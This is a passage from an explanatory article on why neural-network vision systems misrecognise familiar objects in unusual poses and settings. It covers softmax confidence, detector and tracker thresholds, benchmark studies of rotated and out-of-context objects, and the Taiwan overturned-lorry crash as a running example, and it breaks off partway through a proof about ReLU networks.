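# Brittle recognition in neural-network vision: unusual scenes, temporary arrangements and sudden changes of label

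## What does it mean for a vision network to be brittle?

A vision network is a program that takes an image and describes its content, most often by naming the objects in it. Its developers collect pictures that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the labels, so nobody has to write rules for telling a lorry from a bridge. Vision networks sort photographs, assist with medical diagnosis and identify what is on the road ahead for automated-driving systems. They are usually accurate on pictures that resemble the ones in their training. Engineers call a network brittle when its answer changes greatly after a change to the scene that would not affect how a person interprets it.

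A lorry lying on its side across a traffic lane is a useful example because any driver recognizes it, but few collections of road pictures contain one. On 1 June 2020 a car drove into such a lorry on Taiwan's National Highway 1. *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (Taiwan English News) reports that the driver told police his car was travelling at about 110 km/h on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Neither driver was hurt. *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (Fox News, 2020) describes traffic-camera footage in which another vehicle slows and steers round the white lorry as the Tesla approaches. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, collects more press reports. The crash is a realistic example of an unusual scene, but these reports don't establish why the car hit the lorry. The claim about Autopilot is the driver's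 own, and roadside footage cannot show what label, if any, the car's software gave the lorry.

Later sections return to a simplified version in which the lorry lies across the lane in clear weather. A car approaches at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and its camera takes ten frames a second, so the car travels three metres between frames. From 150 metres away, it has five seconds, or fifty frames, before it reaches the lorry.

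### From pixels to a label

Each frame reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the usual format, in which each point of the grid (a pixel) holds three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, and none of them marks where the lorry ends and the road begins.

The network puts these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The last layer produces one raw number for every label on a fixed list. This number is the label's score, or logit, and it can be positive or negative and of any size. To turn scores into probabilities most networks use the softmax function, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*,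 state in its standard form. With K labels and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The network then returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose the list has only three labels, "lorry", "building" and "road sign", and one frame of the overturned lorry gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented). Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the answer is "lorry" with a confidence of 0.63. If the next frame gives scores of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18, and the answer changes to "building", although no score has moved by more than 0.8.

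Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all three would not change the probabilities. It also divides all the probability among the listed labels, so an object that belongs to none of them still receives one of those labels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of hazards by four engineers at Bosch, calls this a "closed world" assumption. It is one reason why confidence can mislead.

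### From a label to an object with a history

A car's vision system must locate objects as well as identify them, so a single label for the whole image is of little use. A detector is a network that finds the objects in an image and gives each one a rectangular box, a label and a confidence. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) contrasts the two classic designs. R-CNN detectors first propose regions of interest and then classify them, while YOLO predicts boxes and label probabilities together in one pass, fast enough for 45 frames a second. The YOLO family has long dominated real-time work, according to *Beyond the Survey* (2026), a study of detection and tracking. Detectors built on transformers, an architecture that relates all parts of an image to one another, handle complex scenes and partly hidden objects well, but the computation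 they require has kept them less common in tracking systems.

A detector tends to produce several overlapping boxes for one object, and a clean-up step keeps the most confident of them. Most systems then discard every box whose confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also discards more real objects. In *Beyond the Survey*, a standard measure of detection accuracy improved as the threshold rose from 0.2 and began to drop once it passed 0.6. With any fixed threshold, a small difference in confidence can determine whether a detection reaches the rest of the system. If the threshold is 0.5, a lorry detected at 0.51 is kept and one detected at 0.49 is discarded.

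The tracker is the software that links detections across frames into one object with a history and a predicted path. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every known object's box should be, typically with a Kalman filter, which assumes a steady velocity and corrects its estimate with each measurement. The tracker then compares the predicted and detected boxes by their overlap (the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) and chooses the pairing with the best overall fit. A matched detection extends the object's track, and a confident detection that matches nothing starts a new one.

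In the tracker of *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), which follows earlier designs here, a new track needs several matches in a row before the software confirms it, and a single miss before then deletes it. This rule keeps out false alarms that last for one frame. Once a track is confirmed, the software keeps it through a run of misses using only its predicted position, for a number of frames that depends on the design. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead and a tracker that loses the object after nine consecutive missed detections, and calculates that five further misses lead to a crash. In the lorry example, nine frames last 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 metres, and it travels another 15 metres in the next five frames.

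### The sample behind the network

What a network can recognize depends on the pictures it was trained on. For each labelled picture, training computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. If the object is a lorry, a probability of 0.63 for "lorry" gives a penalty of 0.46, and a probability of 0.14 gives a penalty of about 2. COCO, a standard dataset for object detectors, has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 80 categories. Even a collection this large is a sample, and the training distribution is the range of scenes, with their frequencies, from which the sample came.

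Frequency matters because the average error in training normally gives every picture the same weight. If one lorry picture in 100,000 shows the vehicle on its side, getting all of those wrong barely raises the network's average error. Abrecht and colleagues contrast this with how safety engineers calculate risk, which is to multiply how often a situation arises by how much harm it can do. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight or add more pictures of them, but only if they think of those cases first.

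An out-of-distribution input is an image of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. Sometimes the object itself is new. When electric scooters appeared on the roads, many detection datasets had no examples of them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to class scooter riders as pedestrians. The overturned lorry is instead a familiar object in an unusual configuration. "Lorry" is one of the labels, and the training set contains thousands of examples, so only the pose and place are unfamiliar.

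Collecting more pictures helps, but it cannot cover every possibility. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* that the number of ways in which objects can partly hide one another grows exponentially. If a vehicle has ten visible parts, and each part may be bare or covered by any of five things, there are some 60 million combinations for one vehicle from one viewpoint. Networks often recognize things in arrangements that were not in their training data, which is why they are useful at all, but a stream of unfamiliar scenes makes mistakes more likely. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a hazard analysis for driving, lists failure to detect objects in unseen conditions among the potentially fatal hazards.

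### Brittleness across scenes and across frames

Abrecht and colleagues define a vision network as brittle if its prediction can change greatly in response to input changes that preserve local semantics, meaning what is present at a given place in the scene. A person judges whether the meaning has stayed the same. Counting altered pixels would not work, because changes that preserve the meaning can alter many pixels or very few. The definition covers two forms of brittleness, which need different tests.

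A network is brittle across scenes if it fails to recognise an object when only its pose, its surroundings or the things near it change. In the Bosch catalogue's example, Wang and colleagues pasted a guitar over part of a photograph of a monkey in a jungle, and the network then mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird. They presume this happened because the training pictures showed people with instruments and birds in jungles but no monkey with a guitar. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports a similar failure in detectors, which missed an elephant in many of the positions where it was pasted into a living room.

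Newer work suggests that the problem is not limited to those older networks or to artificial, pasted pictures. In *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024), four detectors, including a YOLO model and a transformer, all missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in a distorted posture in frames from road-accident videos. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, which searches an image for whatever a line of text describes. The researchers inserted a synthetic robot at random points on a street, and the misses clustered in particular places, although the object was always a robot. Because the insertions were synthetic, the result is better evidence of sensitivity to position than of failure rates on real roads.

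A vision network is brittle across video frames when its answer changes even though nothing of substance in the image has changed. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) show two neighbouring video frames of a fox that a person cannot tell apart. The network gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one frame and 63% in the other, so with a threshold of 50% it would detect the fox in only one of them. Repeated sharp changes like this over consecutive frames are called flicker, and how often flicker occurs in real video has to be measured.

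The lorry example shows why the two forms need separate treatment. A detector that is brittle across scenes may mistake the lorry's pale roof for background in all fifty frames. Its output is steady, but the tracker never receives a detection. A detector that is brittle across frames may find the lorry in some frames and miss it in others. Suppose its confidence in "lorry" over one second is 0.62, 0.41, 0.66, 0.58, 0.37, 0.64, 0.59, 0.44, 0.61, 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects the lorry in six of the ten frames. But a tracker that needs three consecutive detections, and drops a tentative track at the first miss, never confirms the lorry, and by the end of that second the car is 30 metres closer. A constant confidence of 0.53, the average of those ten values, would have confirmed the track by the third frame.

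### Error, uncertainty and attack

A network is brittle when it gives different labels to an image and a slightly altered copy of it, whereas an ordinary error is a mismatch between one label and the truth. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes this distinction precise. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to image x, y the true label, and ε(x) a slightly altered copy of x. Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y, and stability is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), which does not depend on the true label. A network can therefore be wrong without being brittle, for instance if it misses a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden behind a van and keeps missing them in every similar view. A network that labels every picture "road" is perfectly stable but useless, so stability is valuable only together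 with accuracy.

Low confidence can be appropriate. If the lorry lies in thick fog 150 metres away, 0.5 may be the right figure. Guo and colleagues call a network calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A car can respond sensibly to a well-calibrated low confidence, for example by relying more on its other sensors. A network is brittle when its confidence swings while the evidence stays the same. Even a well-calibrated network can be brittle, because calibration is averaged over many pictures and can hide swings in confidence about one lorry.

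Researchers also classify uncertainty by its origin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction. In the common usage that *Machine Learning* (2025) describes, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing observed, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. Fog mostly causes aleatoric uncertainty, while an overturned lorry in sunshine causes epistemic uncertainty, because the picture is clear but the network has had too few examples to learn from. The single softmax figure does not show which kind is present.

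Much of the research on unstable networks concerns adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered with a small, carefully computed pattern to force a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe robustness to such attacks as worst-case performance, meaning performance under the most harmful alteration below a certain size. Their own tests measure average performance under noise, blur, weather and slight shifts of view that are not designed to fool the network. The two measures can diverge, so one cannot replace the other. Zheng and colleagues showed that routine operations such as compression, resizing and cropping can change a network's output without any attacker. Abrecht and colleagues, following the safety standard ISO 21448, treat brittleness as an underlying weakness that an attack, a change of light or sensor noise can trigger.

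*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites work on rotation, scaling, cropping and tilting which proposes that testers with limited resources concentrate on the alterations that matter in a given risk scenario. For a car on a motorway, it would be reasonable to test images of lorries rotated by ninety degrees.

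## How well do networks recognize familiar objects in unusual poses and places?

A lorry that has fallen across a lane may show an approaching car its roof or underside, while the road beneath it stays level. Turning a photograph of an upright lorry by ninety degrees does not reproduce this view, because the same side of the lorry still faces the camera and the road and sky turn with it. Turning the whole picture is called an image rotation. An in-plane rotation turns only the object, like a clock hand over an upright background, and an out-of-plane rotation turns the object so that other faces come into view. Large collections of photographs contain few out-of-plane rotations of heavy vehicles, so much of the evidence comes from 3D models, which are digital descriptions of an object's shape and surface that software can draw from any angle.

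### Random poses of 3D models

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that is now about ten years old, so their figures are best treated as historical. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 of highest quality: 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as traffic lights. All 30 belong to categories in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the rendered images showing the objects in ordinary upright views, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs, so the rendering itself did not make the objects hard to recognize.

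The researchers then rotated each object by a random angle about each of three axes, moved it to a random point within the camera's view and rendered it in bright, medium or dim light. They used a plain background because classifiers can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings alone. Inception-v3 labeled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of poses, and its accuracy was low at all three light levels.

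The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 labels. Most had low confidence, with a median of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct answers. But softmax turns a large gap between scores into a high probability whatever the image shows, and a typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence above 0.7. If a system ignored every answer below 0.5, it would discard most of the wrong labels and many of the correct ones, and it would still have no record of the fire engine on the road.

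Small changes in pose sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and altered one property at a time, trying 100 random values for each. Changing the pitch (nose up or down) made the answer wrong in 83% of cases, changing the roll (onto the side) in 81% and changing the yaw (left or right) in 69%. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees in pitch, 9 in roll and 10 in yaw, and a sideways shift of two pixels could also be enough. Each of these figures is the smallest harmful change among 100 random ones, so it does not mean that most changes of that size cause an error.

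The paper's best-known claim is that the errors transfer to other networks. The researchers selected poses that Inception-v3 had labelled wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.9 and showed them to AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of shared blind spots, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong in the same paper. The networks also tended to make different errors, with only 10.1% of AlexNet's and 27.7% of ResNet-50's repeating Inception-v3's label. The result for YOLOv3 is more informative, because it is a detector trained on a different dataset, COCO. It misclassified 75.5% of the poses in a test limited to the 13 objects that have labels in both ImageNet and COCO.

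Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining AlexNet on ImageNet together with misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error on random poses of those objects dropped from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven 3D models outside the training set was still 89.2%. The added poses came from only one 3D model per category, so the network had little chance to learn what different fire engines have in common when they are upside down. The experiment therefore shows that a few examples are not enough, but it is weak evidence against training on unusual poses in general.

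The random poses include many that a camera would rarely capture. A bus standing on its nose, or floating far away at an odd angle, counted as much as a bus lying on its side. Some views also contain too little information for anyone to name the object, and the researchers call labelling arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. The 3.09% figure therefore doesn't estimate performance on real roads. Still, the team found real photographs online that Inception-v3 mislabelled and reproduced their poses with the 3D models, so some of the failures do occur outside the renderer.

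*Objaverse* (2022), a paper that introduced a library of 3D objects, reported a similar result from a larger test. Researchers rendered each object from 12 random angles, and a classifier recognized far more objects in at least one of the 12 views than in a single view. Part of this gap comes from having 12 chances instead of one. A classifier with an independent 30% chance of being right about each view would recognize almost 99% of objects at least once, even if it did no better on upright views.

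### Larger training sets and rotated training pictures

Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3 and AlexNet, which were already old designs. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the test with 38 networks that differed in architecture, size and training method. They chose 17 objects that an ordinary classifier recognized more than 90% of the time when the objects were upright or nearly so. They made 27,540 images by rotating each object in two-degree steps about each of three axes, against two suitable photographic backgrounds and one plain one. Any rotation of more than 10 degrees counted as unusual.

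Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, by an average of 29.5 percentage points. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for the best network to 45.5 for the worst. Architecture and the general method of training made little difference. The amount of training data mattered more, provided that the network was large enough to benefit from it. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images. A much smaller network from the same family, trained on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on less data.

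The amount of training data alone did not determine performance either, because networks from the SWAG family, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny suggest that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, helps to explain this. EfficientNet-L2's augmentation included rotated and slanted copies, while SWAG's used only cropping and flipping. The benefit of augmentation was rather specific. EfficientNet-L2 did very well when the whole image was rotated, but it was less reliable when only the object was rotated against an upright background and when the rotation brought new sides of the object into view. For these out-of-plane rotations, all 38 networks performed worst around 90 degrees.

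This limit arises because augmentation works on flat photographs. Rotating a picture of a lorry's side produces more pictures of its side, but none of its roof. Pictures of the roof have to come from real photographs or from a large stock of good 3D models, and Abbas and Deny considered such a stock lacking when they wrote.

Unexpectedly, the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a turned object, while the best networks did better when the background turned too. The two researchers think that weaker networks draw useful clues from an upright background, and that the best networks are hindered by the mismatch between the object and its surroundings. An overturned lorry on a level road has this mismatch. The stronger networks were more accurate overall, so this is no reason to choose a weaker one, but it suggests that tests with rotated photographs overestimate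 how well the stronger networks recognize overturned objects in upright surroundings.

Real scenes often combine several difficulties, and Abbas and Deny tested this by turning objects about all three axes at once and also shrinking them. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when rotated and small) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small)

A network that is right 80% of the time under each change alone would therefore be right about 64% of the time under both. Measured accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points lower than for upright objects, and the best network was right only 75% of the time. From 150 metres away, the lorry in the running example is both rotated and small. Dusk or a partly hidden cab might reduce accuracy further by the same multiplication, although the experiment did not include those conditions.

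The same 38 networks did much better on photographs of real objects. Abbas and Deny tested them on about 10,000 images in ten categories from CO3D, a dataset made by people filming common objects while walking round them. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer test set of mostly conventional views, and it barely dropped for four networks with very large training sets. Large modern networks apparently have little trouble recognizing ordinary objects from the side or the back. But a person who walks round a bicycle normally films it standing up, and never from underneath, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well networks recognize objects that have fallen over.

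### People and networks on the same pictures

A network's errors on strange poses are less alarming if people make them too. Abbas and Deny found some errors that anyone might make, such as failing to identify a jeep from below, and others that few people would make, such as EfficientNet-L2 mistaking a cannon for a harp. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test to measure the difference between them in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*.

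The researchers used EfficientNet-L2 to choose views of 3D models of 51 objects. For each object they took one upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet-L2 labelled correctly and, where they could find one, a rotated view that it labelled wrongly. This gave 147 images, 96 of them rotated. The viewer chose between the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet-L2 had scored highly, so guessing would be right half the time. Twenty-four people took the test. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise that stopped further processing of the image. They later saw the images again with no time limit.

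The researchers gave the same choices to five networks built only for vision and to seven vision-language models, which take images and text together. Six of these answer in text, and the seventh, SigLIP, scores how well each label matches the image. The revision of February 2025 gives these results:

| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
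| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Rotation made no measurable difference to people who had time to look. The five vision networks lost about a third of their accuracy and averaged 67.1%, which is poor when guessing would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored so close to people that a test of 96 rotated images, each worth about one percentage point, can't show which did better. Four of the other vision-language models scored between Gemini and the vision networks' average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly below that average, and Claude 3 Opus scored below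 chance, which was possible because the researchers chose tempting wrong labels and counted any answer outside the two options as an error.

Nobody outside Google can say with certainty why Gemini did so well. Ollikka and colleagues mention that a vision-language model might reconsider an image in light of the two labels, as a person can, but also that Gemini's training may have included more pictures or more rotated objects. The 3D models were available online, so its training data may have included the test objects themselves. Rewording the question also changed the scores on the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had misidentified, lowering Gemini's from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

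The choice of images puts the networks at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet-L2 had already mislabelled, and networks tend to fail on the same images. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others. Ollikka and colleagues cite a failure rate of about 14.5% for EfficientNet-L2 on random poses. If the test had included difficult images at that rate, the five networks would have averaged roughly 76% instead of 67%. People would still be well ahead, since they scored nearly 100% on both groups of images. The images were also synthetic and had no background, which isolates the effect of rotation but leaves out the clues, helpful or misleading, that a real road would provide.

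People needed time to recognize rotated objects accurately. When they saw an object for 40 milliseconds, they were barely more accurate than the vision networks. At 150 milliseconds they had closed most of the gap to their accuracy with no time limit, when they took two seconds on average and made almost no mistakes. The extra time may let the brain accumulate evidence, send signals back through earlier stages of vision or move the eyes to another part of the object. A standard vision network makes a single pass through its layers and does the same amount of computation for a simple image as for a difficult one. A car's network does receive further frames, but in the first second of the lorry example the car only moves from 150 metres away to 120 and sees almost the same side of the lorry throughout, so the network repeats much the same computation.

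It would be tempting to conclude that a vision network is like a person with only a moment to look. The pattern of errors contradicts this. Ollikka and colleagues compared viewers in pairs with a statistic called error consistency. Two viewers agree about an image if both are right or both are wrong, and some agreement will happen by chance. If they are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images, the expected agreement is

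c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement that the researchers observed. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, then κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The vision networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people who had 40 milliseconds. All of the networks failed on a stretcher that most people identified, for example, and called it a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches. The researchers' explanation is that networks lean on details where people lean on overall structure. It rests on a handful of examples, and they say that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately. The shared errors have a practical consequence in any case: a second network of the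 same type is a poor check on the first.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

The experiments so far rotated one object at a time. A towed boat on a motorway, or a sofa in the middle lane, may be upright but still hard to recognize because of where it is. *The Elephant in the Room*, the best-known demonstration of this, pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. More troublingly, the elephant also affected how the detector labelled other objects. The detector stopped reporting a cup and some books and changed the label of a chair to "couch", although the elephant did not always overlap them.

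To measure how common this was, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position they compared the detector's boxes for the original objects with the boxes it had produced before the pasting. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between boxes with matching labels was below 0.5, with missing boxes lowering the average. They found that 20.6% of positions were affected, but the figure fell to 4.5% when they discarded every position where the pasted object covered one of the original boxes. Pasted objects can therefore affect detection at a distance, but much less often than the pictures of the elephant suggest.

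In one of the paper's experiments, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When the researchers also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat", and when they then put random noise outside the box, it became "dog". The label evidently depended on the surroundings as well as on the animal. Detectors are built to use the surroundings because these usually help to identify something small or half hidden, but in an odd scene they provide misleading information. The step that removes overlapping boxes can spread the disturbance further. If a pasted object hides the strongest box in a cluster, a weaker box that would have been deleted may survive, with a different label.

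The researchers point out that cutting an object from one photograph and pasting it into another leaves abrupt edges, which natural images do not contain, and the detector may be reacting to those edges instead of the strange combination. They also copied objects within a single photograph, and labels still changed. For example, the detector labeled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". So labels can change even when the combination is not new to the detector, although these copies also have cut edges.

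Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem in *ObjectNet* by collecting real photographs. They recruited almost 6,000 people online to photograph household objects in their own homes. Software assigned each person a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and an animation on the phone showed how to place the object. After manual checks, the dataset contained 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113 kinds, six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people identified the objects about 95% of the time.

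Barbu and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of room, rotation and camera angle. For each kind of object, they ranked the settings of each factor from easiest to hardest for ResNet-152. Averaged over all objects, the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest settings was about 20 percentage points for rotation and 15 each for room and camera angle. Ranking exaggerates these gaps somewhat. Even if rotation made no difference, some rotations would score higher by chance, especially those with few pictures, and would be ranked as easier. Further training on eight ObjectNet pictures of each shared category raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 raised it only to 50%.

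Borji's reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), argues that the original test mixed object classification with object detection. The classifiers name one object per image, but many ObjectNet photographs show cluttered rooms, and a classifier that named another object in the room would have counted as wrong. Borji recommends either cropping each image to the object first or using a detector. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) summarizes his results and reports that classifying the object in isolation removes a large part of the drop in accuracy. This makes ObjectNet weaker evidence that networks fail on unusual poses and stronger evidence that they are sensitive to surroundings, which is also a form of brittleness. For a car, the distinction affects the remedy, because a detector that finds the right region of the image has already excluded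 some of the clutter.

### Vision-language models and odd scenes

Gemini's score in the test by Ollikka and colleagues shows that the old gap can close, at least for a single rotated object on a plain background with two labels to choose from. Other tests of vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 had less favourable results. They mostly cover models released in 2025 or earlier, many of which have since been replaced, so the scores may understate what the newest models can do.

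*RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify how far a photograph had been rotated. The leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect on upright images and more than 70% correct on upside-down ones. Quarter turns were harder and the results less stable. Changing the instructions or the extra information supplied could alter accuracy substantially, in one case from 44% to 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash at 270 degrees. Naming the rotation is a different task from naming the object, and a model may identify a lorry but fail to recognize that it is on its side. Both facts matter for a driving system, since they affect whether it should expect the lorry to move.

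Rotation can also change a model's account of the entire scene. In an example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Gemma-3, an open model from Google, described a rotated photograph of a herder with horses as a man hanging upside down above water, with ducks nearby. One example can't give a failure rate, but it illustrates a risk peculiar to models that answer in text, which can invent a coherent scene around a mistake where a classifier would return only a wrong label.

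The most useful of these tests for objects out of context is *ORIC*, by Li, Ling and colleagues (2025). They used COCO photographs, so the images had no pasted edges. A language model helped them select objects that were present but hard to recognize in their setting. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to find objects that would have suited the scene but were absent. Eighteen vision-language models and two detectors that search for whatever a text describes did markedly worse on these cases, both missing objects that were present and reporting objects that were absent. The equivalent errors on a road would be to miss a lorry lying across lanes, because lorries are not normally found in that position, and to report a kerb or barrier that roadworks have removed. Ollikka and colleagues had deliberately excluded the effect of surroundings, so their results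 are compatible with these. A model may recognize an object in a strange pose well when nothing surrounds it and still make mistakes when the surroundings are misleading.

Scores are lower still in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a benchmark of images that contradict common sense. On questions about what kind of object an image showed, LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 19%, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 32% and one commercial model 43%. The researchers attribute the errors to the models relying on which things usually occur together. Most models also scored only around 30% on questions about colour, which is normally one of the easier properties to identify. These are small or older models, and the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, but the errors on colour suggest that learned associations can override even a plainly visible property.

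## Why can a wrong answer come with high confidence?

Most of the wrong labels that Alcorn and colleagues collected from Inception-v3 had low confidence, but some had high confidence, and those are harder to guard against. If a network labels the overturned lorry "building" with a confidence of 0.4, the car's software can treat the label as doubtful and slow the car, but it has no reason to do so if the confidence is 0.997.

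### What softmax compares

Suppose a network has only two labels, "lorry" and "building". Its confidence then depends on a single number, the gap g between the higher score and the lower one:

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−g)]

When there are two labels, a gap of 1 between their scores gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Scores of 12 and 7 have a gap of 5, and so do scores of −20 and −25. The first pair might come from a clear photograph of a lorry and the second from an image that barely resembles either label, but both give a confidence of 99.3%. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which might have shown that the image was unfamiliar.

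The formula also has no option for "none of these", so even an image unlike anything in training receives one of the listed labels. Conversely, the probabilities can suggest doubt when a picture clearly shows two of the listed objects. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. When a picture contains both, the network assigns each label a probability of 0.5, even if the features of both animals are clear.

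Many detectors have a "background" label, or an equivalent score, for regions that contain none of the listed objects, but developers train it mostly on ordinary road, sky and verge. A lorry's pale roof may look more like these than like the side of a lorry, so the detector can label it background with high confidence.

Training tends to produce large gaps between the scores for different labels. With two labels, the usual training penalty for a correct answer with gap g is log[1 + exp(−g)], which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The penalty never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gap long after the label is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows the effect in a network that decides whether a picture contains a vehicle or an animal. The network's probabilities were closer to zero and one than its accuracy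 justified. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note that the exponential in softmax turns small differences between scores into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise into a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, compared with the 10% that an even split among the ten digits would give.

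### Moving away from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks, the scores for different labels move further apart as the input becomes less like anything in training. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Because a ReLU's graph is two straight lines joined at a corner, layers of weighted sums and ReLUs divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

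According to the theorem, multiplying all the pixel values of almost any image x by a number α makes the softmax probability of one label approach 1 as α grows without limit. The only condition is that no region gives two labels exactly the same weights, and normal training would hardly ever produce a region that does.

The proof follows the straight line that the image traces as α grows. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. So once the line has left a region it cannot come back, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the score of label k is

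score of k = α·s_k + a_k

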